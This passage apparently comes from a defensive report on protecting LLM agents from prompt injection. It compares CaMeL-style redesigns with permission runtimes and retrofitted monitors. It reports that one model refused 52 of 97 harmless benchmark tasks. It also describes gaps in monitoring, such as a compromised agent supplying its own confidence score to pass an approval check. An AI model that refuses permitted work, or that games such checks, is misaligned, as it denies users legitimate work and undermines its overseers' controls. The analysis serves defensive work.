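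Results for Fable 5 on the modified AgentDojo are hard to interpret. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark looks like an attack, but also that it completed 69.1% of those tasks without CaMeL. The two figures can't both describe the same runs unless some refused tasks counted as completed.

None of these tests used CaMeL's security policies, so they measure only how well it protects the choice of actions. Policies would also limit where data can go, but would probably block some legitimate work. The developers had to describe the exact format of every tool's output, because the planning model writes code to read that output before the tool has run. A company that adopts CaMeL would have to do the same for its own tools.

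Adding strict rules to an existing agent can also make it complete fewer tasks. FORGE's provenance policy lowered GPT-4o's completion rate on AgentDojo by 21 points. This is only a rough comparison with redesign because the benchmarks and models differ, but it gives little reason to expect that a strict retrofit will reduce task completion less than a redesign would.

*CaMeLoT*, from September 2026, combines CaMeL with temporal logic, a way of writing rules about the order of events. The aim is to verify the program before it runs, including that required steps eventually happen. Such a check could find that a plan never pays an approved invoice, which stopping the run can't fix.

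### Runtimes built around permissions

Other developers keep the ordinary loop, in which the model reads results and chooses the next call, but build the runtime around permissions. The evidence for three such systems from 2026 differs widely.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) is for agents that change themselves by loading new skills, writing tools or starting other agents. It separates what an agent can request from what it may do, so a new tool brings no new permissions. A call runs only if it has permission for the particular resource, stays within the limits of the task and its budget, and has approval from a policy or a person. A person's approval can't replace a missing permission. The checks sit at the function that accesses the file or service, so a new tool can't bypass them. A separate check controls where sensitive data may go.

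In 33 scripted tasks, Agent libOS allowed 119 effects, none of them unauthorised, and refused no permitted ones. With a simple confirmation wrapper, 20 of 64 effects were unauthorised. Zhang deliberately made the wrapper basic, so this isn't a fair test of a careful retrofit. Agent libOS still allowed no unauthorised effects after one of its approval checks was removed, so the tasks don't show that this check is needed.

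Zhang also ran 12 longer workflows with a real model, including a refund task that contained a malicious instruction, and all 12 were safe. With so few runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Zhang makes no claim about the delay the runtime adds.

The evidence for Metis supports narrower claims. Yu tested Metis's permission gate with one permitted and one forbidden change through each of five routes, including a shell command and an MCP tool, and the gate decided all ten correctly. The test didn't carry out the changes. Metis also resolves every approval request in a batch before any call in the batch takes effect. That should prevent the leak Khan found, in which a payment goes out while an email awaits approval, but Yu doesn't report testing for that failure with live models. Yu also didn't test prompt injection.

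Agentao has four permission modes, from read-only to full access, and applies the same checks to local tools, MCP tools and sub-agents. Jin and colleagues illustrate it with three examples and say they haven't evaluated it quantitatively.

The published procedure is also less strict than its description. It refuses unknown tools and malformed calls, but it allows any known tool that no rule covers, unless the tool's own settings require confirmation. A new `pay_invoice` tool without that setting could therefore run unchecked. In one published example, the agent may send a reply to a customer if its confidence is at least 0.9. The model supplies that confidence as an argument, so a model under an attacker's influence could write 0.95.

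None of the three prevents untrusted text from influencing the model's choice of action, as Zhang says explicitly. They do make it harder for a call to bypass the monitor, which is an improvement on many retrofits. But the main argument for redesign still applies, and a company would still have to move its agent to a new runtime.

### The reply from those who retrofit

Many companies can't redesign the agents they depend on. They may have bought the agent from a vendor, or the employee who wrote it may have left. ARMO, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the matter, argues that for people who run agents written by others, the design patterns are most useful as a guide to what those agents leave unprotected. The operator then has to cover those gaps from outside the agent.

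A retrofit is also much faster than a redesign. A developer can add a monitoring hook in an afternoon and remove it if it causes trouble. The old agent keeps running during a redesign, so it needs a monitor even if the company has decided to replace it.

The most serious objection is that some general-purpose work can't be fully planned in advance. If an employee asks why a supplier's bill has doubled, the assistant may have to open a contract mentioned in the invoice, a step it can't plan before reading the invoice. CaMeL can handle some such cases, but only if the planning model writes branches for them in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this limitation because their patterns are meant to stop agents from doing arbitrary tasks.

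Redesigned agents need monitors too. CaMeL checks policies at every tool call, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend sandboxing all agents and, where practical, asking users to confirm sensitive actions. A redesign can therefore reuse much of the work done for a retrofit, such as finding every tool with a side effect and writing down who may receive which data.

### Which tasks suit which choice

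Redesign makes most sense when the steps are known before the agent reads anything, as in paying an invoice. The agent extracts an amount and an account number, compares them with the supplier's record, and pays or asks a person. Strangers write the invoices and a payment is hard to reverse, so a guarantee is worth some lost flexibility. The task also needs few tools, and their outputs have a fixed format that a planning model can use.

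A retrofit suits work in which each step depends on the last one's findings, such as research or debugging. It is easier to justify when people can undo the agent's actions and most of its input comes from inside the company. It also suits an agent that the company will replace within months. If the agent has to read strangers' documents, hold secrets and send data out in an unpredictable order, a monitor will either miss some attacks or block much of the work. Removing one of those three abilities may help more than adding another rule to the monitor.

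The finance assistant does both kinds of work, so the company could split it. The existing agent would keep answering questions about documents, behind a hook and without `send_email` or `pay_invoice`. A small new program would handle payments, using a quarantined model to read each invoice and ordinary code to check the account. To request a payment, the existing agent could pass only an invoice number to the new program, which would look up everything else.
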